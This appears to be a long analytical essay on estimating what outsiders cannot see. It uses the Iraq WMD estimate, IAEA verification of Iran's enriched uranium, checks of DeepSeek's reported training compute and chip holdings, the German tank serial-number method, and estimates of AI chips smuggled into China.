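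### Whether the judgement was reasonable at the time

Defenders of the estimate reply that Iraq's conduct made it reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds. It had lied to inspectors and obstructed them for years, then kept them out for four more, even though its refusal to cooperate prolonged severe sanctions. A government with nothing to hide would seemingly have had good reason to let inspectors in. Foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, also suspected that Iraq had such weapons.

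Duelfer's team later found that Saddam feared Iran and wanted it to believe that he might still have the weapons, even as he tried to persuade the UN that he did not. Outsiders had underrated this motive. Iraq had also destroyed its stocks secretly and without proper records, so it could not easily have proved that they were gone.

Robert Jervis, who studied the Iraq failure, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. This seems right for the general belief that Iraq had kept some weapons. It is a weaker defence of the specific claims about tubes and trucks, or of the agencies' "high confidence". The agreement of foreign intelligence services is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they shared many of the same assumptions and some of the same sources.

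The defence is even weaker for early 2003. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. The agency had corrected one of the estimate's main arguments in less than four months, but the American agencies did not revise the estimate before the invasion.

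### How the IAEA lost sight of Iran's centrifuges

In Iran, inspectors lost access in stages. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and unusually close monitoring. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began abandoning its commitments step by step.

On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places beyond the declared nuclear sites. Inspectors could still enter the declared enrichment plants and continued to measure how much uranium Iran enriched, but they lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges.

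The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes a stopgap that Iran and the agency agreed on. The agency's cameras would keep recording, and the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the nuclear deal, inspectors could use the recordings to learn what they had missed.

The purpose was to preserve the unbroken record that inspectors call continuity of knowledge. Suppose an inspector weighs a container of uranium, seals it and leaves a camera running. If the seal and the recording are intact three months later, she does not have to weigh it again or check whether somebody swapped it. If the camera was off for a week, she can weigh the container again, but she cannot tell what else happened in the room that week.

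An incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj in June 2021 damaged some of the monitoring equipment and destroyed data. Iran allowed new cameras there in December, but the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. In June 2022, Iran announced that the monitoring equipment would be removed, including 27 cameras. The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the existing data if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks, but Iran did not allow this.

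Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said at the time that "no one can go into an agreement without knowing what your baseline is", in remarks quoted by the International Crisis Group. The IAEA (2022) warned that September that it would have considerable difficulty confirming Iran's stock of centrifuges, even with complete records and extra inspections. By November the IAEA (2022) thought it could eventually establish a new baseline, but that the months without cameras would remain uncertain.

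The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency will not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and stocks. Before the strikes of June 2025, the agency could still count more than 20,000 centrifuges installed in the three enrichment plants it was visiting, but it did not know how many others Iran had made since February 2021 and kept elsewhere.

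### The last count of enriched uranium

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. IAEA inspectors stopped work the day the bombing began, and the agency withdrew them all by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared that agreement void in November.

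The IAEA's final count put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. The count was unusually current because inspectors had visited Fordow, a heavily protected enrichment plant, on 10 June and a pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235 and weapons usually need about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is complete by 60%. Grossi has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

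Inspectors had physically verified 432.9 kilograms of the total, according to a footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency estimated the other eight kilograms, less than 2% of the total, from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records.

Since then the agency has not seen any of this uranium, although standard practice is to verify such material every month. It has turned to commercial satellite images. These showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 60%, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The images also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency said it could not confirm the nature or purpose of that activity.

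### How the baseline ages

The 440.9 kilogram figure is still a good estimate for 13 June 2025, but it becomes a less reliable estimate of the current amount each month, and a simple projection shows how quickly.

The IAEA reported that the 60% stock had grown by 32.3 kilograms between 17 May and 13 June 2025. That is 27 days, so Iran was adding about 1.2 kilograms a day, or 36 kilograms in a 30-day month. If production continued unseen at a monthly rate *r*, the stock after *t* months would be:

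**stock = 440.9 + *r* × *t***

The table uses two production rates. The first, 36 kilograms a month, assumes that the strikes did not reduce output. The second, 3.6 kilograms a month, assumes a small hidden plant with a tenth of the old output. The last column shows how little might remain in the known stores if up to 20 kilograms a month could leave unnoticed, a figure chosen only for illustration. All amounts are in kilograms.

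| Months since the last count | Iran's total at the old rate | Iran's total at a tenth of the old rate | Least left in the known stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| 1 | 477 | 445 | 421 |
| 6 | 657 | 463 | 321 |
| 12 | 873 | 484 | 201 |
| 17 (November 2026) | 1,053 | 502 | 101 |

At the old rate, the gap between the most material Iran could have and the least that inspectors would find where they last saw it grows by 56 kilograms a month. Grossi estimated that about 440 kilograms could make ten bombs, so each month adds more than one bomb's worth of uncertainty. The eight kilograms that inspectors had not verified in June 2025 soon become trivial by comparison.

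The production column uses the old rate, which is almost certainly too high because the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew. In October 2026 Grossi said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The movement column is too cautious, because nothing limits Iran to 20 kilograms a month and it could have emptied a store in a few nights. On the first day of the strikes, its foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials", which could well have included moving them.

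A projection also fails if the rate changes after access ends. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* recounts that Iran announced in November 2024 that it would quadruple its monthly output of 60% uranium. If this raised output to 36 kilograms a month, the earlier rate was about nine. Over six months at the new rate, Iran would have made 216 kilograms, but an observer who had lost access that October and projected the old rate would have expected 54.

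Weight alone would not show how close the stock is to use in a weapon. If Iran enriched all of it to 90%, the stock would be closer to weapons use but would weigh less, at most about 294 kilograms, because the same uranium-235 would be in less material.

Anyone who projects forward from a rival's last downloadable AI model has the same problem, and usually knows the rate of improvement less well than the IAEA knew Iran's monthly output.

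People often keep quoting an old baseline as if it were current. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) states that Iran "maintains" 972 pounds of uranium enriched to 60%, which is the previous June's figure of 440.9 kilograms converted to pounds. The same article quotes the IAEA as saying it cannot give any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

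### What the IAEA could confirm in November 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again stopped its inspections. In June it inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but Iran gave it no access to other sites and no information about them. In its report that month, the IAEA listed what it could not verify, including the size of the uranium stock, the number of centrifuges, and whether Iran had stopped enriching.

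In its next available report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared uranium to a weapons programme, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It could not confirm the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or the location of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. An unofficial Persian text of the report, Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, shows that inspectors returned to Bushehr in September and October, but that Iran refused every other inspection the agency announced in the period.

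The agency is especially worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still near the plant. That may well be right, but inspectors have not confirmed it by measurement.

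The IAEA has been more careful than the American agencies were in 2002, because it does not treat its inability to rule out diversion as evidence that Iran has diverted anything. A government deciding what to do about Iran will still want a best guess, and will have to base it on the same kinds of evidence that misled analysts about Iraq. The Business Times reports that the State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The reward may attract a genuine insider, but it also gives people a reason to invent what American officials want to hear.

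If inspectors return, they can establish a new baseline by weighing whatever uranium Iran shows them. Any shortfall would be hard to interpret, because Iran could attribute it to the bombing and might be telling the truth. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that at the IAEA's board meeting in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, blamed the loss of continuity on the attacks, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*.

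Najafi's argument affects what outsiders should infer from Iran's refusal, though it doesn't narrow the range of possible uranium stocks. A country secretly building a bomb would keep inspectors away from its uranium, but so might a country that feared someone would bomb the uranium as soon as inspectors had located it. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would be in peacetime. Saddam's secrecy also had an explanation other than hidden weapons.

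## What outsiders knew about DeepSeek before and after January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Unlike Iraq and Iran, which had shut inspectors out, DeepSeek let anyone download its models and published papers on how it built them, but many Americans whose job was to follow AI were still surprised.

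### What was public before R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. In May 2023 the journalist 于丽丽 (Yu Lili, 2023) published *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview with Liang Wenfeng, the founder of both companies. She reported that High-Flyer had built one computer with 1,100 AI chips and then, in 2021, a second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s for 1 billion yuan. No more than five companies in China were thought to own over 10,000 such chips. Liang said he was aiming for artificial general intelligence, mostly hired recent graduates, and expected to publish most of his results.

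In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model called V2 and charged about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their own prices. Liang gave another interview that July, which the newsletter ChinaTalk later translated. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he says that nobody on the V2 team had come back from working abroad, and that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. ChinaTalk's introduction says that an early version of R1 had beaten OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, on several tests, and calls DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". The translation was public by 31 December 2024, when ArnoldIT's blog post *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed it.

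DeepSeek released its V3 model that December, along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which gave the model's size, the amount of training data, the number of chips and the cost. The paper also mentioned that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an R1 model. By the end of December, anyone following the company could have known that it had a reasoning model and that an early version did well on tests.

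### Who was surprised

Fortune (2025) reported that the fall in technology shares on 27 January wiped over $1 trillion off American stocks, and President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries". The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", according to FDD's *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025). Investors were reacting partly to V3's low training cost, which had already been public for about a month.

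OpenAI was surprised too. Before releasing its first reasoning model, it told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's relations with the military and intelligence agencies. DeepSeek caught up five months later, so the estimate was about right. But The Washington Times (2025) quotes Mulligan as saying that OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

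The claim that American intelligence agencies gave no adequate warning comes mainly from an opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. Senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and the article infers that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. It concedes that outsiders can't know what the agencies knew, because much of their work is classified. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar claim but supports it by quoting the Cipher Brief article, so it adds no evidence.

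Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, told a House subcommittee that DeepSeek had caught Washington off guard (Fist 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). He said the government's first reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own account of its models because the government lacked people who could analyse them quickly. His complaint covers Washington in general and does not show what the intelligence agencies had written.

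There is some evidence on the other side. Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, but this doesn't show that the Pentagon had assessed DeepSeek's capabilities. When Budd (2025), a Republican senator, and his colleagues wrote to the Pentagon about it, they were concerned that staff had connected to Chinese servers. Stronger evidence comes from former officials, who told CSIS that by December 2022 the government understood that Nvidia could legally sell China chips similar to those the government had just banned. At least some officials therefore knew that Chinese laboratories could still buy good hardware.

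The officials would have been surprised whether the agencies had written nothing or had written a good paper that nobody senior read. An intelligence failure is plausible, but the public evidence does not establish one.

By the last week of January, anyone with enough computing power could download DeepSeek's R1 and test it. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reports that Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking that week whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says". Someone had suggested to him that China might be lying.

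### Checking the V3 training figures

Many people doubted that DeepSeek could have trained V3 with as little computing as it reported. Outsiders can test DeepSeek's claim using three numbers from the V3 paper.

The first is the number of parameters, or weights, which is 671 billion for V3. Only 37 billion of these are active at a time, because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters among many "experts" and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The second number is the amount of training text, 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The third is the 2.664 million hours of chip time that DeepSeek reports for pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

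Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the prediction, and about four more work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. So:

**operations ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴**

The reported chip time comes to 9.6 billion seconds. Dividing the operations by that gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip.

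DeepSeek says it used H800s, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. An H800 has the same processing power as an H100 but slower connections to other chips. Its rated speed is about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have run at about 35% of their rated speed. The claim is plausible, because chips in large training runs spend much of their time waiting for data and commonly achieve 30% to 50%. DeepSeek also did some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip can do twice as fast, so the chips could have done the work at a lower share of their rated speed.

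| Input | Reported value | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion, 37 billion active | Both, from the downloadable model and its published design |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | Nothing directly |
| Pre-training time | 2.664 million H800 hours | Only whether it is physically possible |

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) added up V3's parameters layer by layer and reached the same total, 671 billion. Its sums also give roughly the right number of active parameters if each token passes through nine experts per layer, as V3's design specifies.

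The check would have exposed a large lie, but a smaller one could have passed. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the hours it reported, each chip would have had to perform about 3,400 trillion operations per second, well above even its 8-bit rating. If the run had really taken twice as long as reported, the chips would have been working at about 17% of their rated speed, which is poor but possible, and the published figure would look just as plausible as it does now.

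DeepSeek's figures are also consistent with each other. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip hours per trillion tokens, which gives exactly 2.664 million chip hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 54 days on its 2,048 chips. This is only weak evidence that the figures are true, because anyone inventing them could have made them consistent.

### What $5.6 million paid for

The V3 paper adds 119,000 hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 hours for post-training, which turns the model into a usable assistant. The total is 2.788 million hours. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

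The paper states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, chip purchases and the cost of running the finished model for users. (CSIS says it leaves out post-training too, but the paper includes that at $10,000.) CSIS concludes that DeepSeek was not deceptive, since its paper was clear about what the figure covered. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) compares the headlines about a $6 million model to treating one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

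A company with a large stock of chips could truthfully report the same cost for one run. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips as fast as the H800, that stock could supply 2.788 million hours of chip time in under two and a half days. The 2,048 chips it used would be about 4% of the stock.

### The estimate of 50,000 chips

Patel and colleagues at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated on 31 January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. CSIS gives the breakdown as 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s, and puts spending on servers at $1.63 billion. SemiAnalysis put the cost of operating them at another $944 million.

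The count of 50,000 Hopper chips overstates DeepSeek's strength. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed, so for training, the 30,000 H20s were worth about 4,500 H100s and all 50,000 chips were worth about 24,500. The H20 compares better at running finished models because it has fast memory. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer.

SemiAnalysis disclosed only part of the basis for its estimate. CSIS says SemiAnalysis cited anonymous industry sources, and the public part of the article refers readers to a separate product for the detailed analysis. The article also says Nvidia had made over a million chips for China in nine months. DeepSeek could easily have obtained 30,000 H20s from that supply, but the production figure does not show that it did. The $1.63 billion works out at about $27,000 for each of the 60,000 chips, which is a reasonable price. But SemiAnalysis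 probably calculated the spending from the chip count, in which case the two figures are not separate evidence.

ChinaTalk had already published the figure of 50,000 chips in 2024, as a "best guess" by Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's chief analyst. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, though ThePrint notes that he offered no evidence. He may have been repeating Patel's guess and naming the wrong chip, so his claim adds little support for the figure.

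The evidence that DeepSeek used H800s is better. CSIS cites the industry analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of V3's design features are useful mainly for getting around slow connections between chips. A laboratory training only on H100s would have had much less reason to include them, so the design is a fairly good sign of which chips DeepSeek used.

DeepSeek may have had H100s that it did not disclose. Nvidia could never legally sell them to China, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to keep quiet about any it owned. The House Select Committee on the CCP says DeepSeek appears to have built its model on chips that needed an export licence. If DeepSeek did have 10,000 H100s, it must have obtained them through smuggling or some other way around the export rules.

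On this evidence, DeepSeek probably had far more chips than V3 needed, but the figure of 50,000 is an informed guess.

### Did counting chips mislead anyone?

AI Frontiers cites R1 to argue that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to a rival's progress, because better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same hardware. This is true, but it does not explain the surprise well, because the chips High-Flyer was publicly known to own were already enough to train V3. Ten thousand A100s, each rated at 312 trillion operations per second and running at the 35% of rated speed calculated above, could have done V3's pre-training in about five weeks. In practice it would have been harder, since A100s lack the 8-bit format DeepSeek used. Still, anyone counting chips in 2023 would have put High-Flyer on a list of about five Chinese companies to watch.

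The count alone could not show how good DeepSeek's models would be, but CSIS thinks an analyst could have made a rough estimate, because DeepSeek's efficiency continued an existing trend. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, while SemiAnalysis mentions estimates of four and ten times.

These rates do not fully account for V3's low cost. According to Fist, V3 cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable American models from eight months earlier. Over eight months, costs would fall by a factor of 2.5 if they were falling fourfold a year, and by a factor of 4.6 if they were falling tenfold. DeepSeek probably did somewhat better than the trend, and the costs are probably not fully comparable. An analyst using the trend would have expected a strong model that was cheap to train, but would have overestimated its cost.

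DeepSeek may also have saved effort through distillation. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, and CSIS considers the evidence quite strong because early versions of DeepSeek's models often claimed to be ChatGPT. Those claims are weaker evidence than they seem, since a model could learn to make them from the many ChatGPT answers people have posted online.

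Chip counts were more useful for judging how many people DeepSeek could serve. When its app became popular, the service had outages and DeepSeek stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a shortage of computing power was much more likely. DeepSeek could not keep up with demand even though many of its chips may have been H20s, which are good at running models.

### Would reading have been enough?

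Fist pointed out that DeepSeek's research was public and that people knew it relied on American chips. The Cipher Brief says the signs were there "if one knew where to look", though it admits the benefit of hindsight. Some of the signs it lists, such as a large new office and a home city that subsidised computing, are weak because they would also have applied to many companies that failed. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s and the V2 paper were much stronger signs. An analyst also didn't have to search the whole Chinese technology industry, because Liang's interviewer in 2024 counted only seven large-model start-ups in the country.

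People who followed DeepSeek closely were less surprised. SemiAnalysis had been writing about it for months, and its chief analyst had thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. This suggests that much of the surprise came from not reading what was available.

OpenAI's reaction is harder to explain this way, because its staff presumably did read research papers. Liang said in July 2024 that V2 surprised Silicon Valley because people there expected Chinese companies to follow rather than innovate. CSIS reached a similar conclusion about the later models. Someone with that expectation could read the V2 paper and still assume that an American laboratory would be the first to match o1, much as analysts in 2002 interpreted new reports about Iraq in light of what they already believed.

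Suspicion of DeepSeek also led some people to dismiss it too readily. CSIS reports that some commentators called its results fabricated in the first week after R1's release, although researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of them. Devdiscourse's *Senators ask US to probe data security issues with DeepSeek* later described a growing belief in Washington that DeepSeek's capabilities "may have been exaggerated". Outsiders could settle that question for the released models by testing them, and they have since tested later models, including V4, in the same way.

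How much outsiders can learn from papers also depends on what a laboratory chooses to publish. The R1 paper gave no figure for computing power, so outsiders could not use it to repeat the check that had worked for V3. SemiAnalysis suspects that DeepSeek left the figure out because it would have revealed how many chips the company had, but DeepSeek may simply have been protecting a commercial secret.

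## Counting the AI chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought many in anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because researchers see only the smuggling that somebody has uncovered and have to guess the rest.

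### How the Allies counted German tanks

In early 1943, American analysts at the embassy in London began to study the serial numbers on captured German equipment. They started with tyres, then collected about 1,200 tank chassis numbers from log books, repair records and the tanks themselves (Ruggles and Brodie, *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, 1947).

In the textbook version of the problem, the tanks carry the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total. If the Allies capture *k* tanks and the highest number among them is *m*, then:

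**estimated total = *m*(1 + 1/*k*) − 1**

Suppose they capture five tanks, numbered 14, 47, 89, 132 and 150. There must be at least 150 tanks, and probably more, because they are unlikely to have caught the last one built. The 145 unseen numbers below 150 fall into five gaps, averaging 29 numbers each. Assuming one more gap of that size above 150 gives an estimate of 179. The formula gives the same answer, 150 × 1.2 − 1 = 179. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) proves that the formula works in general.

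A sample of five tanks also limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. If there were 273 tanks, the chance that all five captured tanks would have numbers of 150 or lower would be about (150/273)⁵, or 5%.

After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the real monthly estimates with German production records:

| Month | Tanks built, by German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
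|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

Conventional intelligence estimates were four to eight times too high. They relied on pre-war factory data and on reports from agents and prisoners. The reports contradicted each other so badly that an analyst could find support for almost any figure.

The formula assumes that the numbers run consecutively from a known start, that the Allies are equally likely to capture any tank, and that nobody has falsified the numbers. The real chassis numbers had gaps, because German manufacturers started each new tank model at a fresh block of 100 and often left the end of the previous block unused. The analysts noticed that 42% of the Mark II numbers they had collected fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last, and they used this pattern to estimate how many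 numbers the Germans had skipped. They also checked the results against the separate serial numbers on engines and gearboxes.

The assumption that each tank was equally likely to be captured was also doubtful. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) calls it "tenuous", though the tank estimates were good anyway. The estimates for assault guns were much worse, because the people collecting numbers in the field preferred tanks and neglected assault guns. Analysts underestimated assault gun production by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943.

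They made a different mistake with the V-1 flying bomb. They estimated from the numbers on its parts that Germany had built 18,000 in June and July 1944. Their count of parts was about right, but Germany had probably built no more than 6,000 bombs, because the factories didn't have enough sheet metal to assemble the rest.

AI chips also have serial numbers, and Nvidia knows how many it has made. But outsiders have no sample of the chips in China, because nobody is collecting Nvidia chips from Chinese data centres. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) contrasts this with the Russian case, in which Ukrainian soldiers recovered Western chips from captured weapons and researchers could trace them.

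### Estimating from the cases that came to light

Every smuggled chip leaves the legal supply chain outside China and reaches a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total twice, once at each of these points. Both times it used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs and reports the spread of the results.

The first estimate, of diversion, starts with court documents and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. They describe about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, that smugglers allegedly diverted or that have gone missing. Two cases make up almost 90% of this:

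- American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent them on to China. Epoch converts this to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly puts only $510 million worth in China, but it alleges that most of the front company's servers went there.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 chips are worth about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has shown publicly that they are in China.

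Epoch then makes two adjustments. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, so it multiplies by a reporting accuracy of about 80%. Most smuggling probably never comes to light, so it also divides by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has become public, with a median of about 25%. Doing this with the middle values gives:

**282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e**

Epoch's own median for diversion is much lower, about 530,000, because Epoch first discounts the two big cases. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. The midpoints are about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. With 30,000 from the smaller cases, the starting figure falls to 191,000, and the same calculation gives about 610,000.

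The rest of the difference may come from the detection rate, for which Epoch gives two different ranges. In the main text it is 10–80%, with a median of 25%. In a footnote it is 10–60%, with a median of 24.5%. Epoch does not say which one the simulation used, but its results fit the wider range better. To test this, suppose the detection rate follows a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be double the median or more as half of it or less, and that every value in Epoch's range for each big case is equally likely:

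| | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of 10–80% | about 540,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Detection rate of 10–60% | about 620,000 | 235,000 to 1.7 million |
| Epoch AI's published result | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |

The simulation therefore probably used 10–80%, but a lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 28%, not 25%, whereas the footnote's figures are exactly consistent.

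### How much depends on the detection rate

The choice between the two ranges matters less than the width of either. Starting from 191,000 H100e and an accuracy of 80%, the total for different detection rates would be:

| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch's figure draws on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch expects a higher rate for chips than for some other kinds of smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. But Grunewald and Fist report that the American agency that enforces the chip rules had only one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which suggests that it misses a lot of smuggling.

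Big schemes are also probably easier to notice than small ones, so investigators may have found most of the smuggled chips even if they have missed most of the smugglers. A rate taken from tax evasion does not show whether this is true.

The method can also overstate how much a new discovery should raise the estimate. If prosecutors uncovered another scheme as large as the one alleged at Supermicro, an analyst who kept the detection rate at 25% would add about 450,000 H100e to the total. But the discovery would also be evidence that prosecutors catch a larger share of smuggled chips than the analyst had assumed, so the increase should be smaller, perhaps close to zero if the analyst had already allowed for undiscovered schemes of that size.

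Comparing independent investigations could give a better estimate of the share of smuggling schemes that prosecutors detect. If reporters working on their own found ten schemes and prosecutors already knew of four of them, this would suggest that prosecutors detect about 40% of schemes. In practice, the two groups learn of some schemes from each other through indictments and news reports, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too high.

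### Estimating from the sellers in China

Epoch's second estimate measures resale by multiplying the number of vendors selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each sells. This method does not require knowing the share of smuggling cases that are detected.

The vendor count comes from a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for about half to double the number found, giving a 90% range of 38 to 150, and Epoch uses the same range for 2024. For 2025, when there was less reporting, Epoch widens the range to 20 to 200.

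Sales per vendor are even less certain. The range, again from Grunewald and Fist, is 204 to 12,000 chips a year, with a geometric mean of about 1,600. Multiplying that by 75, roughly the middle of the vendor range, gives about 120,000 chips in a typical year. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, so the total would be roughly 146,000. Epoch's simulation produces a higher estimate because a few very large vendors pull up the average.

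Grunewald and Fist found that press reports implied average sales of only about 200 chips a year per vendor. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell just 15,000 chips. They had good reason to assume higher sales, since reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, but their estimate depends heavily on how common such orders are. Reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, though the largest sellers may also be the best at avoiding press attention.

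Sales of smuggled chips seem to have grown in 2025. In April the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of banned chips over the next three months, about $400 million through one company. Epoch raised its upper limit for sales per vendor during that period.

The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

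### Why the combined range may be too narrow

To get its final figure, Epoch averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median is still closer to the resale estimate, because both estimates have long upper tails, which pull the median up when the draws are averaged.

Averaging also narrows the range, because a very low draw from one estimate is usually paired with a more ordinary draw from the other. If the two estimates are roughly lognormal, the chance that the total is below 300,000 H100e is about 20% under the diversion estimate alone, about 11% under the resale estimate alone, and only about 5% under the combined estimate. Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, but this confidence comes partly from the averaging.

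The narrowing is justified if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but the methods share some evidence. Five cases appear in both, though they total only about 9,000 H100e, and the chips the Financial Times found on sale may include some of the alleged Supermicro shipments. An analyst who thought one of the two methods was right, but did not know which, would give a 90% range of about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

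### Do the other estimates confirm it?

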